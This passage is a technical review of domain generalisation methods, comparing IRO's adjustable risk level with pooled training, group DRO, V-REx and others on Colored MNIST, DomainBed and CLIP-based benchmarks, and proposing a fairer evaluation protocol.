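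An operator could also keep both single models and use the better one for her λ. On the bike data, the maximum regret of this pair is at most 0.66. It could be lower than IRO's 0.42, because the average-risk model may do well where the worst-case model does poorly, but the published maxima are not enough to determine whether it is.

### Coloured digits with known test domains

In the extended version of Colored MNIST, each domain has a number e, the probability that a red image has label 1. In seven of the ten training domains, e lies between 0.01 and 0.14, and in the other three it is 0.58, 0.70 and 0.99. In the eleven test domains, e runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Regret is now the gap in accuracy between a method and the best classifier for the same test domain, and the maximum is over test domains instead of over λ.

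The table shows the percentage accuracies in three test domains. The last two columns give the maximum regret as printed and as calculated from the accuracies.

| Method | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | Printed regret | Recomputed regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 | 46.9 | 45.9 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
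| Quantile risk minimisation | 67.8 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| V-REx | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Infinite task learning | 96.0 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| IRO | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 27.9 | 26.5 |

Three of the printed regrets are wrong by 1.0 to 1.4 points, but correcting them does not change the ranking. The main text also gives infinite task learning an accuracy of 63.1 at e = 0.5, while the appendix gives 61.3, probably because someone transposed the digits.

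IRO nearly matches pooled training at e = 0 and roughly matches the invariant methods at e = 0.5 and e = 1. But its row in the table uses λ = 0 in domains like most of the training domains and λ close to 1 in the others. These results therefore assume an operator who knows what kind of domain she faces and chooses λ to suit it. Every other method except infinite task learning uses one fixed model in all the domains, so its operator could not act on that knowledge.

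IRO is meant to let a doctor use such knowledge, but she could also use it to choose between two ordinary models, one from pooled training and one from quantile risk minimisation. She would then get 96.1 per cent at e = 0, 69.1 at e = 0.5 and 72.1 at e = 1. Her largest regret would be 27.9 points, against 29.7 for IRO.

The appendix gives accuracies for all eleven test domains, so the calculation extends to the full range:

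| What the operator has | Largest regret | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM and quantile risk minimisation | 27.9 | 75.5 |
| ERM and group DRO | 24.5 | 74.4 |
| ERM and V-REx | 31.5 | 74.9 |
| IRO | 29.7 | 74.7 |

These figures assume that the operator always picks the better model for her domain. The most natural menu is ERM and group DRO, because these methods target the two ends of IRO's scale. This menu has the lowest regret, but at e = 0.5 its accuracy is only 64.5 per cent, five points below IRO's. The menu with V-REx has higher regret than IRO, so picking a favourable pair after seeing the results gives the menu an unfair advantage. Singh and colleagues report no error bars for this experiment, and the mean accuracies differ by about a point. On these figures, IRO performs about as well as two separately trained models.

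IRO's accuracy is 7 to 8 points higher than that of infinite task learning for e from 0.4 to 0.6, about 2 points higher at e = 0.9 and e = 1, and almost the same for e up to 0.3. Both methods let the operator adjust a setting, so this difference does not depend on who knows the test domain.

### What the digit experiment can measure

Maximum regret over test domains is a poor measure of what a dial adds. A model that classified perfectly by shape and ignored colour would be right 75 per cent of the time in every domain, and its largest regret would be 25 points. A perfect version of IRO would also have a regret of 25 points at e = 1, because its most cautious predictor would rely on shape. IRO's advantage over the shape-based model is at e = 0, where it is more than 20 points more accurate, but maximum regret does not reflect this.

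A further problem is that, with these training domains, an ideal learner would predict the same labels whatever λ the operator chose. The ten values of e average 0.277, so if the domains are equally large, a model that predicts label 0 for red and label 1 for green is wrong on 27.7 per cent of the pooled training images. A model that reads shape perfectly is wrong on 25 per cent, and even the model trained on grey images is wrong on only 26.5 per cent. Following shape is therefore the best rule for the average, and it is also the best rule at every higher λ.

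Pooled training nevertheless produced a network that mostly follows colour. Training ran for only 600 steps, and colour is much easier to learn than handwriting, so the network may have learned colour well before it learned shape. If so, IRO's 95.8 per cent at λ = 0 is due more to incomplete training than to the average-risk objective. A cleaner experiment would include fewer reversed domains. With e = 0.09, say, in place of 0.99, the colour rule would have an average error of 18.7 per cent, and the average-risk objective at λ = 0 would clearly favour it. But the training data would then lack a domain where colour is strongly reversed, which IRO needs to learn the shape rule at high λ. Training on more ordinary domains and one reversed domain would meet both needs.

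### How the starting point affects the results

Singh and colleagues follow a procedure from Eastwood and colleagues in which the methods with a fixed goal start with 400 steps of pooled training. They consider this initial training unsuitable for IRO because it could bias the network towards one level of caution. They report each method's best result over the starting points. This favours the methods compared with IRO, but choosing the better starting point by its test accuracy uses information that an engineer would not have.

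Their results on the original Colored MNIST show how much the starting point matters. The dataset has two training domains and a test domain where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Random start | Start from pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Group DRO | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| IRM | 52.5 | 69.7 |
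| Quantile risk minimisation | 53.4 | 71.4 |
| V-REx | 55.2 | 71.6 |
| IRO | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| Infinite task learning with variance penalty | 68.4 | 64.6 |
| IRO with variance penalty | 71.4 | 65.4 |

Plain IRO does no better than pooled training here, as expected, because its objective favours predicting from colour at every value of λ. Adding the variance penalty from V-REx raises IRO's accuracy to 71.4 per cent, close to the 73.5 per cent achieved by training on grey images.

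From a random start, IRO with the penalty is 16 points better than V-REx. Infinite task learning with the same penalty is 13 points better than V-REx, so IRO's adaptive choice of λ accounts for only about 3 points of the gain. The penalty vanishes at λ = 0, so both methods do ordinary pooled training at low λ while they learn to equalise risks at high λ. This may have the same effect as the 400 preliminary steps. A method that is less sensitive to the starting point would help an engineer who cannot tell which one to use.

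### Pooled training on established benchmarks

The digits are an unusual test because the relationship between colour and label reverses between training and deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) to compare methods on more varied data. It contains seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, photographs from wildlife cameras, and objects shown as photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches. They compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM and group DRO. They gave every method 20 random trials to find good settings for each test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

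Under the same conditions, no method exceeded ERM's average accuracy by more than a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best results from earlier papers on four datasets, and ERM did better on all four. On the dataset of photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches, for example, it scored 85.7 per cent against 84.5. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. They do not claim that the specialised methods can't help, and they note that some might also improve with these techniques.

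The experiments also showed that which method performs best can depend on how the engineer selects among the 20 trials. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and those for the digits are averages over test domains, with each domain left out in turn.

| How the engineer selects the settings | ERM, digits | IRM, digits | ERM, all datasets | Best rival, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
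| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points on the digits when labels from the test domain are used to choose the settings, but the two are within about 2 points when they aren't. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that researchers should clearly mark any result that relies on test data. The same standard applies to IRO's digit results, because Singh and colleagues chose λ to suit test domains they already knew.

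The DomainBed results do not show that pooled training is safe in general, because in most of the datasets, with the exception of Colored MNIST, the style of the images changes while their meaning stays the same, so a good image model can work in every domain. DomainBed's training procedure may also put invariant methods at a disadvantage. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the original IRM experiment used 25,000 images per training step, whereas DomainBed uses fewer than 512, and smaller batches make it harder to estimate what is stable across domains.

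DomainBed also measures average accuracy, which is the criterion at λ = 0. A method that gives up some average accuracy to protect against bad domains will look worse by that measure. Group DRO, for instance, scored 33.7 per cent on the largest dataset, DomainNet, against 41.2 for ERM. This is a real loss, but the average does not measure what an averse operator would gain.

Later comparisons on DomainBed include other methods with a fixed risk criterion. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) compares its own method with V-REx, quantile risk minimisation and group DRO, and reports that its method scores 10.1 points higher than group DRO on DomainNet. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals and camera locations. It finds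 that most methods perform about as well as ERM, and reports gains for its own method on nearly all the datasets it used.

Research on causal features also challenges invariance. Nastl and Hardt stated their finding in the title of an early version of their 2024 paper, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*. Singh and colleagues cite the paper to support the view that a feature can help in new domains even if its link to the label varies. On this view, Colored MNIST, where the link reverses, is a poor guide to ordinary data.

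### Benchmarks with large pretrained models

The DomainBed study used networks pretrained on about a million labelled photographs. Current methods often start from CLIP, a model trained to match hundreds of millions of images with their captions. CLIP can classify images without further training by choosing the class description that best matches each image.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested a range of methods on five DomainBed datasets with an open version of CLIP. They used the settings that each method's authors recommend instead of giving all methods an equal tuning budget.

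| Method | All images | Well matched before training | Poorly matched before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL (aligns features across domains) | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| No further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| CLIPood (stays close to the pretrained model) | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domains | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

ERM was 6 points worse than the original model without further training, presumably because training on a few domains overwrote useful features. CLIPood, which averages the new weights with the old ones and keeps the outputs close to those of the original model, was more than 12 points better than ERM. The rule that nothing beats ERM by more than a point no longer holds for these models. But CLIPood's gain comes from preserving what the model had already learned. CORAL, which favours features with the same distribution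 in every domain, still did no better than ERM.

The last two columns divide the images by how well the pretrained model matched them with the right label. All methods did much worse on the poorly matched images. Pretraining has not solved the problem of domains that are new to the model. On photographs from wildlife cameras, CLIPood labelled only 19.9 per cent of the poorly matched images correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for a model whose training included the test cameras.

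How the engineer carries out pooled training can matter more than which method she chooses. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trains only a linear classifier on CLIP features of the pooled data. On the photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches, it reports 96.7 per cent accuracy with a CLIP model of the size that Teterwak and colleagues used, whereas their ERM reached 85.2. The two versions of CLIP had different pretraining data, so the comparison is rough. With a larger CLIP model, pooled training reached 98.6 per cent, and using information about the domains brought little or no further gain. So few errors remain that this dataset is of little use for comparing attitudes to risk.

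Other datasets leave more room for improvement. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025), the new method scores 53.7 per cent on the wildlife photographs, against 47.8 for ERM and 52.9 for the best earlier method. On DomainNet it scores 47.5, against 44.0 for ERM and 47.0 for the best earlier method. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) adds its method to a version of ERM with CLIP and raises average accuracy over five repetitions from 77.0 to 78.1 per cent. Specialised training can therefore improve on ERM, but the latest methods are often only about a point better than their strongest rivals.

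It is also unclear whether the test domains are new to models of this kind, because pretraining data collected from the web contain many sketches, cartoons and product photographs. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that overlap between pretraining and test data often compromises tests of domain generalisation, and calls for harder ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the original DomainBed finding as the reason for a similar study of models that combine several types of data.

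### Credal methods on the same benchmarks

A limited search of preprints found no test on DomainBed of IRO or any other method that uses credal sets, though one may exist. IRO's published results on images come only from coloured digits.

The closest experiments to a test on realistic shifts use tumour images and online comments, which also appear in WILDS. Wang and colleagues tested which tumour images to send to a pathologist, but did not compare training methods on average or worst-case accuracy. Chen and colleagues' experiment on online comments included no new domain. Other credal experiments examine set size and coverage on familiar data, while *Structured Credal Learning* tests its theorems on simulated data.

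*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) uses WILDS, but its models output sets of labels, not sets of probability distributions. In new domains, these sets included the correct label more often than the predictions of ordinary methods did, and they were much smaller than the sets from a robust version of conformal prediction. Researchers could test credal predictors on established benchmarks in the same way.

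### A fair comparison

A fair test of IRO needs several unseen domains for each trained model, because the CVaR of a single risk is the same at every λ. The usual procedure leaves out only one domain at a time. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes leaving out a whole group of domains for one of its six datasets, which is more suitable. WILDS also has datasets with many test domains, such as reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews. Some test images should be ones that the pretrained model matches poorly with their labels, so that the test does not mainly measure what the model learned in pretraining.

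All methods should start from the same pretrained model and get the same amount of computation, including for tuning. If IRO uses ten values of λ to adjust its distribution and ten more to update the network, one step takes about as much computation as twenty ordinary steps. The same amount of computation could train twenty separate models, or try twenty settings for one model as DomainBed does. Researchers should also compare random and pretrained starting points for each method and choose between them without test data.

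Researchers should choose λ without using test labels. They could fix several values beforehand, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, and report every method's CVaR across the test domains at each value. This would measure whether IRO performs well at the λ an operator chooses. To test the advice about majority and minority domains, the researchers could give operators a short description of each new domain, or some unlabelled images, and record the λ each operator chooses before anyone looks at the results.

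Experiments should compare IRO with pooled training, group DRO, V-REx, quantile risk minimisation and infinite task learning, as well as with a set of perhaps three models trained for low, medium and high λ. The researchers have to choose that set in advance, and operators who pick a model from it should get the same information as those who set λ in IRO.

The results should include the accuracy in every test domain and the variation between complete repetitions of the study. If each method's maximum regret had a standard deviation of 2 points across repetitions, about ten repetitions of each method would be needed for a difference of 1.8 points, like the one between IRO and the menu of ERM and quantile risk minimisation, to reach two standard errors.

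IRO would be worth its extra computation if it had a lower CVaR than separate models trained at fixed values of λ, either at levels between those values or at high λ, where the separate models learn from few domains. If infinite task learning did as well as IRO, a single model with an adjustable λ would still be useful, but engineers could train it with a fixed distribution of λ and skip IRO's adaptive search.
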